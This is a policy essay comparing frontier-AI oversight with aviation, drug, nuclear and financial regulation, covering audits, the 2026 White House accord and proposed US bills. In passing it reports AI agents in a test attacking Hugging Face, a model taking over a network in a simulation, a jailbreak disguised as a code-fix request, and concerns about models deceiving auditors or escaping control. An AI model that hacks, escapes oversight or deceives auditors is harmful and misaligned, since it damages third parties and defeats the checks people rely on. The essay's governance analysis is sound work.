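Delegation is hard to avoid, and it has not made American aviation unsafe overall. The FAA delegated heavily between February 2009 and January 2025, and in that time no accident on a major American passenger airline killed more than one person. The MAX is better evidence of the risk in letting a company that wants to sell an aircraft judge how bad a failure would be, because Boeing's judgment determined how much safety the rules required. AI companies are in the same position whenever they decide whether a model has crossed one of their own danger thresholds. A government checking them would also start with less expertise than the FAA had, and would lack decades of accident reports to compare their claims with.

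### Certifying countries

In late 1944, delegates from more than 50 nations met in Chicago to agree on rules for flights between countries. The Americans wanted open competition, while the British wanted an authority to allocate routes and regulate fares. According to Regroup Playbook, the delegates never really settled this, but they found it much easier to agree on weather reports, air traffic control and pilots' licences.

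The result was the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency whose standards now fill 19 technical annexes. Each country writes the standards into its own law and enforces them, and ICAO itself has no power to ground an airline. Much of the pressure to comply comes from other countries. When the FAA judged in 2021 that Mexico's aviation authority fell short of ICAO standards, Mexican airlines could not open new routes to the United States until Mexico regained its rating two years later.

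*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, August 2023) proposed something similar. An International AI Organization would certify countries whose regulation of AI meets international standards, and leave individual companies and projects to each country's own regulator. Member countries could ban imports of goods "whose supply chains embody AI" from uncertified countries and refuse to sell those countries specialised chips. A country might have to adopt both restrictions to get its own certificate, so uncertified countries would lose more trade as membership grew.

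An international body would need far fewer inspectors for this approach than for the chip checks Shavit proposed. Countries could keep different laws as long as those laws met the minimum. The approach also gives governments a commercial reason to regulate, which nuclear-style inspection mostly doesn't.

The import ban would be difficult to enforce, though. An airport official can see which country's airline has landed, but a customs officer inspecting washing machines can't tell whether somebody designed the motor with an uncertified model. Open-weight models don't pass through customs. The ban would work best on chips and on AI services that large companies sell openly, since a government can block those services.

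The other difficulty is China's size. Mexico needed access to the American market more than the United States needed Mexican airlines. China makes a large share of the world's goods and some of the best open-weight models, so if it failed certification, many countries would find a reason to give it another chance. Trager's scheme does little to make the United States and China agree on standards, though it could probably get smaller countries to comply once they had agreed.

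### Medicines and reactors

Gary Marcus used drug approval as his model for overseeing AI in 2023. In the United States, a company tests a new drug in the laboratory and on animals, and needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before giving it to people. It then runs trials on larger and larger groups, and cannot sell the drug until the FDA approves it based on the results. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, recommended in December 2023 that regulators borrow several features of this system for foundation models. The developer would have to prove that its model is safe, and regulators would check the model at several stages of its life, with the access they need to verify the evidence.

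In 2024 Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell examined whether FDA-style regulation would suit AI, and thought that simply copying it would work badly. A drug is a definite substance with a dose and an intended use, while a developer can keep changing a model and its customers can build other products on it. Drug companies also have a clearer idea than AI developers of what kinds of harm to look for. A bad drug harms the people who take it, but a model can also harm people who never used it. Carpenter and Ezell still thought regulators might overcome some of these problems through experience and better tests.

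Approval for sale also comes too late to prevent accidents in the developer's own laboratory. Drug regulation addresses this by requiring companies to get permission for human trials as well as for sales. The AI equivalent would be requiring permission to give an agent internet access during training.

Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed the nearest American counterpart. High-risk systems would have to be shown to be safe in isolated government facilities and get federal approval before release, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). AI companies would also need a public charter, renewed every ten years. Her plan is not yet a bill, and it doesn't define "AI company".

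Reactor licensing is stricter still. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission must approve a power plant before construction and again before operation, and its inspectors work permanently at every plant. But the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island convinced the industry that it also had to police itself. Public support for nuclear power had fallen from 69% in 1977 to 46%, according to Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, even though only one plant had failed. In December 1979 the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends experienced staff from other plants to inspect each one.

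Akhil Bhardwaj, who wrote the Live Science article, thinks leading AI companies are "hostages of one another," like nuclear operators, and could review each other's models before release. This would get around the shortage of expertise in government. But an OpenAI engineer reviewing Anthropic's next model would be inspecting a competitor's product, which was rarely a problem for nuclear peer reviewers because American power companies mostly served separate regions. INPO, the nuclear industry's peer-review body, also had a federal regulator behind it that could shut a plant down, and Bhardwaj agrees that private oversight works only inside a wider system of public authority.

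### What exists in 2026

In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit outside evaluators, who are the nearest equivalent to inspectors at a nuclear plant. Gadinis reports that METR had already spent a month in the spring with unreleased models at four companies at once. But the companies decide what outsiders may see. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* describes access that companies grant for one release at a time, under confidentiality agreements.

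*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) ranks audits on four levels by how much confidence they justify. At the lowest level, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them, and the best audits of January 2026 reached only this level. At the second, auditors see more confidential information and look at the whole company. At the fourth, they could rule out serious deception, but the third and fourth levels are not yet feasible. The researchers want audits to cover models that a company uses only internally, and they want findings to expire when the model changes enough to invalidate them.

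On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers of oversight. The company monitors its models, including for unintended hacking. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator checks this again. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the problems get fixed.

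This is a sensible structure, and it covers training as well as release. But it has no counterpart to the FAA's design standards. The government does not appoint the auditor or prescribe a method, and the companies will work out standards among themselves. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary. The law firm Arnold & Porter points out in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that such commitments can gradually shape what people expect of a reasonable company, even one that did not sign. The accord might therefore be cited in court against a careless developer.

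*Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) reports that Illinois will soon require frontier developers to hire independent auditors, and that California will start designating and overseeing the organisations that verify AI risks. The two measures complement each other, because an auditor hired by the developer has a reason to be lenient unless someone else can revoke its right to audit. Brundage and colleagues want a national "auditor of auditors" with that power, modelled on the board that oversees American accounting firms.

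The White House has also considered an independent regulator with industry input, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). It would again be patterned on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which brokers fund. In Demis Hassabis's version, companies would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of hacking, biological and deceptive abilities. Participation would be voluntary at first and later required to release a model in the United States.

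Industry funding is the obvious weakness. The Council on Foreign Relations article compares the arrangement to that of the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which collected fees from the companies whose bonds they rated. FINRA limits the problem by giving public members a majority on its board. More importantly, it enforces laws that Congress passed, and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it. Ramzanali and Lenhart argue that FINRA functions only because of these laws and this supervision. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, also gives self-regulation a narrow role under public oversight. AI has no equivalent of securities law. Accounts also differ on who would supervise the new body. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, it would report to the Securities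 and Exchange Commission, while Gadinis says that the Treasury wants it to report to a Treasury official.

Gadinis would rather have a private board write standards and independent auditors check them than rely on federal officials. He points to a Supreme Court decision of June 2026 that, by his account, lets the president control every agency except the Federal Reserve. His model is accounting, where more than 140 jurisdictions use standards from a board outside any government. His worry about political control is reasonable after the Fable 5 affair. But the FAA has been part of a cabinet department since 1967, and published technical standards have still given manufacturers a fair idea of what it will demand. A case for the accounting model should also address Enron, whose auditor approved misleading accounts while earning large fees from the company.

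Congress has several bills and drafts to choose from. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, which would require incident reports and independent audits. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) covers a draft that Anthropic privately gave to legislators, under which outside evaluators would have to report an imminent danger to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The arrangements differ most in who could stop a dangerous model:

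| Arrangement | Who checks the developer | Who could block a model | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | An independent auditor or evaluator working with the company | Nobody outside the company | Voluntary |
| FINRA-style body, in Hassabis's version | An industry standards body | The body, once its review becomes compulsory | Proposal |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent auditors | The Secretary of Commerce, by emergency order | Bill in the House |
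| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | A federal judge, at the department's request | Private draft; Anthropic has promised to revise parts |
| Jayapal's charter plan | A new federal authority | The authority, before release | Framework, not yet a bill |

Anthropic's draft sets a high bar. The department would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX three days after the second crash without asking a judge. After the unexplained order of June, Anthropic has good reason to want a court involved, but an order could still take effect immediately and lapse after two weeks unless a judge upheld it.

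## Whether rules for a specific hazard can fit a general-purpose technology

Governments have mostly dealt with dangerous technologies one at a time. *The Path of Most Resistance*, from Perry World House, a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, lists examples, including separate treaties for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and the Chicago Convention for aircraft. Each treaty covers a fairly definite kind of thing, and people broadly agree on what a disaster would look like. AI models have many different uses, including writing letters, planning lessons, translating contracts and breaking into computer networks. Many critics therefore think it is a mistake to compare AI with nuclear weapons, pathogens or airliners, and that it has more in common with electricity or the computer.

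### The comparison with electricity

Economists call electricity, the steam engine and the computer general-purpose technologies. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021), a study of military history, takes three criteria for identifying them from the economic literature. The technology must leave a lot of room for improvement. It must have many different uses in many industries, which rules out the screw, since almost every industry uses it only to fasten things. Its benefits must also depend heavily on changes in other technologies. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor, but much more once they gave each machine its own motor.

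By this definition, every general-purpose technology is dual-use, but many dual-use technologies are not general-purpose. Ding and Dafoe think aircraft have too few kinds of use to count as general-purpose, and they treat nuclear weapons as narrow too. They admit that the boundary is fuzzy and that some scholars include aircraft.

General-purpose technologies also take a long time to have an effect. The US Navy could have used radio in 1899 but took about fifteen years to fit it into its operations, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority on board. Ding told Wang (2025), in *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology*, that the leading countries in past industrial revolutions were the ones that spread such technologies through their whole economies, not necessarily the ones that monopolised the newest inventions. If AI follows this pattern, a government that restricts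 AI models as tightly as plutonium could lose much of their benefit.

Ding and Dafoe were writing about military power and did not draw that conclusion about regulation. Dafoe also co-wrote the 2021 study of the Baruch Plan, so he evidently found both electricity and nuclear history useful comparisons for AI, though for different questions.

### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor, who opposed licensing in 2023, built a policy on the comparison with electricity in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI will be transformative in the way electricity and the internet were, that its effects will take decades, and that people will remain in control. They cite a study which found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but only for 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

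Their case against controlling models runs like this:

1. Whether an output is harmful usually depends on what somebody does with it. A request for a persuasive email to an office worker looks the same from a marketing department as from a criminal who wants the worker's password.
2. A developer who tries to make misuse impossible will therefore block a lot of legitimate work, or fail to stop attackers who split a harmful project into innocent pieces, or both.
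3. Defences work better at the point where the harm would happen. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training protect people from a fraudulent email whether a person or a model wrote it.
4. So governments should mainly regulate uses, sector by sector, and invest in resilience, which is a society's capacity to limit harm and recover from it.

Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for transparency. They support incident reports, early warning systems and whistleblower protection, which they expect to help even if they are wrong about AI. Their position is therefore closer to the 2023 proposals for visibility than the argument about electricity suggests.

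"AI as Normal Technology" rejects licences and bans on open-weight models, partly because such rules would leave everyone dependent on a few models. A flaw in one could then affect every product built on it, just as computer worms spread easily in the 2000s because so many computers ran Windows. The paper also argues that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. That principle is difficult to apply when the evidence changes quickly. When the paper was published in April 2025, a reasonable person could doubt that a model would soon take over a company network without help, but a year later AISI had seen a model do it in a simulation.

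Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to compare AI accidents with nuclear power rather than nuclear weapons. A reactor accident mostly hurts the country that allowed it, so governments have a selfish reason to regulate, and countries did not race to build reactors as they raced to build bombs. This reasoning works for a faulty hospital program, but less well for an agent with internet access, which can damage computers in any country. Their essay does not cover military AI.

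### A few models, and agents that act

The 2023 proposals for frontier models would have put special duties on a few highly capable models rather than on AI as a whole. Electricity shows that a general-purpose product can have a strictly regulated source. The United States licenses each nuclear power station, but this is not generally considered a licence for electricity, which homes and factories use for many purposes.

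This answers the objection well for accidents during training and testing, which happen at the developer's site, just as a meltdown happens at the plant. It is less convincing for misuse, because a model's hacking ability reaches customers in the same product as its ability to edit a spreadsheet, whereas a nuclear plant's customers receive only electricity. A rule that covers only a few models can also affect many people, as the withdrawal of Fable 5 did.

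Electricity also doesn't plan or act, and Ding and Dafoe accept that autonomy sets some AI systems apart from it. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that organisations give a system important work only after it has proved reliable at less important work, so they expect badly behaved systems to fail early. They see AI's risks as "arising primarily from AI deployment rather than from development".

The attack on Hugging Face is hard to reconcile with that. Nobody had trusted OpenAI's agents with anything important. They were taking part in a test, which is where Narayanan and Kapoor expected developers to catch such problems. In Narayanan and Kapoor's favour, better isolation of the test might have prevented the attack, and OpenAI did eventually stop the agents, but only after an outside company had suffered the damage.

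The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* goes much further. It expects AI to begin improving itself in a loop within two to ten years, after which arguments about what it cannot do would no longer matter. The history of electricity can't settle this, because generators did not design their successors. But a government can regulate agents without accepting this forecast, since the accidents of 2026 involved models that already existed. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* treats AI both as a powerful technology in the hands of fallible institutions and as a possible route to systems that people cannot control, and argues that policymakers will have to decide before they know which view is right.

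### The accountant and the burglar

An accountant might ask a model to find the mistake in a payroll program, and a burglar might ask it to find a weakness in a bank's software. Both requests rely on the same ability to read code and notice what is wrong with it. According to Anthropic, the Fable 5 jailbreak was an equally ordinary request to fix code.

Rules about how a model is used add nothing new against criminals, who are already breaking the law, while rules about the model itself can easily harm law-abiding users. The Fable 5 directive cut off both groups, and the safeguards that replaced it also blocked some routine coding work.

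Narayanan and Kapoor's email example describes this problem well for single requests, but less well for the agents of 2026. In their example, the facts that would reveal the attack are in the attacker's own software, which gives the model one harmless piece at a time. When an agent takes over a network in 32 steps, a company that runs the agent on its own computers has a record of the whole attack. That record still doesn't show whether the customer had permission, because a security firm hired to test the network's defences would give the same instructions as an attacker.

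The developer can ask customers who want this kind of help to prove who they are and whom they work for. OpenAI did a crude version of this when it gave only a small group of testers the full hacking ability of GPT-6 Astra. This approach regulates access without banning the model or writing rules for a particular industry, but it stops working once somebody publishes the weights of an equally capable model.

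The slow spread of general-purpose technologies is less reassuring about hacking than about jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor returned to the subject in May 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had asked in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* whether AI is normal. By their account, Thompson agreed with them about the labour market but thought AI's unexpected dangers might justify stopping companies from selling some products.

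Narayanan and Kapoor concede that an attacker can do harm without going through the slow process by which organisations adopt new technology. This seems to weaken their argument more than they acknowledge, because a hospital defending itself does have to go through that process, with budgets, training and old machines that are risky to switch off. If they are right that organisations adopt AI slowly, attackers should have an advantage for some time. They accept that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk, and that restricting access to the best models might help in the short run.

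The optimists draw on the history of computer security. Automated tools have long found software flaws on a scale no person could match, and although anyone could download these tools, defenders made good use of them. In the early years, however, teenagers brought down some of the largest websites. This history gives good reason to expect that defenders will eventually recover, but it is little help in estimating the damage before then.

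The May essay also treats a government measure as more "extraordinary" if it responds to a harm that nobody has yet demonstrated, if it burdens people other than the wrongdoer, and if it bypasses normal lawmaking. The Fable 5 directive, issued a month later, was extraordinary on all three counts. California's SB 53 burdens developers too, but it went through a legislature and mostly requires disclosure. These criteria separate good rules from bad ones better than asking whether AI resembles electricity.

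Resilience is difficult too, because somebody has to pay for it. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the US government has done little so far. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, attributes this to incentives, because the benefits are spread across society while the costs fall on a few organisations that would each rather let others go first. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which AI developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies record in advance what they would do in particular emergencies. A regulator could then notice, for example, that a power company's plan depends on help that no AI company has agreed to give.

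### What an analogy can prove

Researchers still draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI, although the two technologies differ in many ways. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Sophia Hatz of Uppsala University in Sweden reviewed 43 works that do this. She searched academic databases and the web for journal articles, preprints and policy reports in English, and followed up their references. Each work had to be mainly about AI risk or governance and draw explicitly on nuclear technology or its history, which she defined broadly enough to include the Cold War. She excluded works that discussed the analogy without examining a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendations, or only proposed extending existing treaties to AI weapons.

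Hatz sorted the 43 works into four problem areas:

| Problem area | An example from the review |
|---|---|
| Early development of a powerful technology | Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project, so Toby Ord doubts that an AI laboratory could keep its lead secret while it finished its safety work |
| International security and strategy | Stafford and colleagues combine arms races with races for patents, and find that spending on safety can increase risk if it encourages a developer to release an immature system sooner |
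| International institutions and agreements | Many authors examine an "IAEA for AI", and most stress its limits |
| Safety rules within one country | Trout looks at nuclear liability law, which can make the plant's operator responsible for an accident, cap the damages and require insurance |

Hatz's main conclusion is that a comparison can be useful even if the policy doesn't transfer. It gives researchers concepts, such as deterrence, for describing how rivals behave. It helps them identify policies that failed, or that worked only because of something AI lacks. It also makes ambitious ideas easier to discuss, because serious people once proposed international control of atomic energy.

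This defence is reasonable, but it makes the analogy suspiciously hard to refute. A nuclear policy that would work for AI counts as a model, and one that wouldn't counts as a warning, so a comparison between almost any two technologies could be defended in the same way. The selection of works also favours Hatz's conclusion, since she excluded critics who rejected the analogy without studying a nuclear case. A review limited to people who were looking for lessons will probably conclude that there were some. Hatz also considered only works in English, which is a weakness for a subject that depends so much on China.

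Hatz can fairly reply that a source of ideas doesn't need to be refutable, as long as the ideas are. "AI is like nuclear weapons" is too vague to test, but it can suggest the claim that a few governments can keep the best chips from everyone else, which evidence about factories and smuggling could refute. The analogy has some value if it leads people to a good question they would otherwise have missed, but the answer has to come from facts about AI.

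Nuclear history is also limited evidence about nuclear policy itself. Hatz notes that scholars have only one such history and cannot rerun it without the treaty or the inspectors. Nobody can be sure how much of the result was luck. A wider range of options may not always be an improvement either, since people have drawn on Cold War history for plans to bomb data centres as well as plans to inspect them.

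Whether a rule for a specific hazard can fit a general-purpose technology depends on what makes the rule work. Nuclear accounting works because bombs need a scarce material that inspectors can weigh, even though uranium also fuels power stations. DNA screening works because a design has to become a physical object. Certifying an airliner, however, depends on knowing what it is for, so that engineers can list the ways a flight could end badly. AI's generality is therefore a serious problem for certifying a model as safe for every purpose, but a much smaller one for counting chips or screening DNA orders.

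AI Frontiers argued against the nuclear framework partly because AI is so general, and recommended the FDA and the International Civil Aviation Organization as better models. These are slightly odd choices, because both depend on products having a definite purpose. They make more sense for AI in a particular product, such as a medical device, than for the general model underneath.

### How the choice of comparison steers policy

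In a survey published in 2023, the legal scholar Matthijs Maas collected 55 comparisons for AI, which according to Hatz include fire, first contact with aliens, climate change, the human brain and nuclear fission. Maas argued that a metaphor can influence policy long before anyone drafts a law, because it affects which problems researchers study and which existing laws seem relevant. One answer may already look natural by the time a judge or legislator has to make a decision.

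Narayanan and Kapoor's account of the encryption dispute shows how much can depend on what a technology is compared to. The US government restricted exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer under the Arms Export Control Act for releasing some. Protesters printed the source code of an encryption program on T-shirts. Treating code as a weapon would let the government decide who received it, while treating it as a pamphlet would give its distributors constitutional protection. Courts and later administrations removed most of the restrictions, and online banking came to depend on encryption.

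Using several comparisons at once is a sensible precaution. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) compares AI with nuclear technology for its extreme risks, with the Industrial Revolution for its economic effects, and with earlier computing for how it spreads. Makrehchi would use ordinary tools such as audits and liability for most applications, and add capability thresholds, staged releases and shutdown mechanisms for those that pose extreme risks. This plan is hard to apply because both kinds of application may run on the same model.

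### The three fields beside AI

Harm is the hardest thing to compare. Mengesha points out that the IAEA has standard categories for nuclear incidents, so people in different countries can quickly understand how serious one is. AI incidents often have no clear category. For example, a model might copy part of itself to an outside computer and then do nothing, or a chatbot might gradually make some vulnerable users more ill. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers Briefing Book* (2026) adds that many AI risks come from interactions between models, institutions and infrastructure, so it may be impossible to blame one product.

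| | Nuclear weapons | Dangerous biology | Aviation | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What governments control | Uranium, plutonium and the plants that process them | Listed germs, and experiments that depend on public money | Aircraft designs, factories and airlines | Large developers' reports and some releases; exports of advanced chips |
| Who holds it | Governments, and companies they supervise | Thousands of laboratories | A few large manufacturers and many airlines | A few leading developers, and anyone who downloads open weights |
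| How people detect a problem | Accounts, seals, cameras, traces of material, intelligence | Laboratory inspections, researchers' own reports, outbreaks, defectors | Design checks, failure reports, crash investigations | Tests, developers' reports, victims' reports; possibly chip records |
| How it spreads | Through production or transfer of material and equipment | Through growth from a small sample, infection and published methods | Through sales of aircraft that authorities can trace | Through copied weights, and through rivals that catch up in months |
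| How people measure harm | Material for one bomb; radiation; deaths | Infections and deaths; danger is hard to predict before an experiment | Deaths and failures per flight hour | No common unit; test scores and incidents that are hard to compare |

AI resembles a different field in almost every row, so many researchers want to combine parts of several institutions instead of copying one.

Lewis Ho and colleagues made an early proposal of this kind in 2023, outlining four possible international bodies. A commission of experts would try to build agreement on the facts, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate. A governance organisation would set standards and perhaps check whether countries follow them, with the International Civil Aviation Organization and the IAEA among its models. A partnership between governments and companies would give poorer countries access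 to advanced AI, as international health partnerships supply vaccines. A joint research project, inspired by the European physics laboratory CERN, would work on safety.

This division would let the experts start work while governments were still arguing about inspections. But the bodies could also undermine each other's work. A partnership that spreads advanced models would also spread their hacking abilities, unless it offered access through a monitored service. The NPT's promise of help with peaceful nuclear technology has a similar drawback, but inspectors can visit the reactor afterwards.
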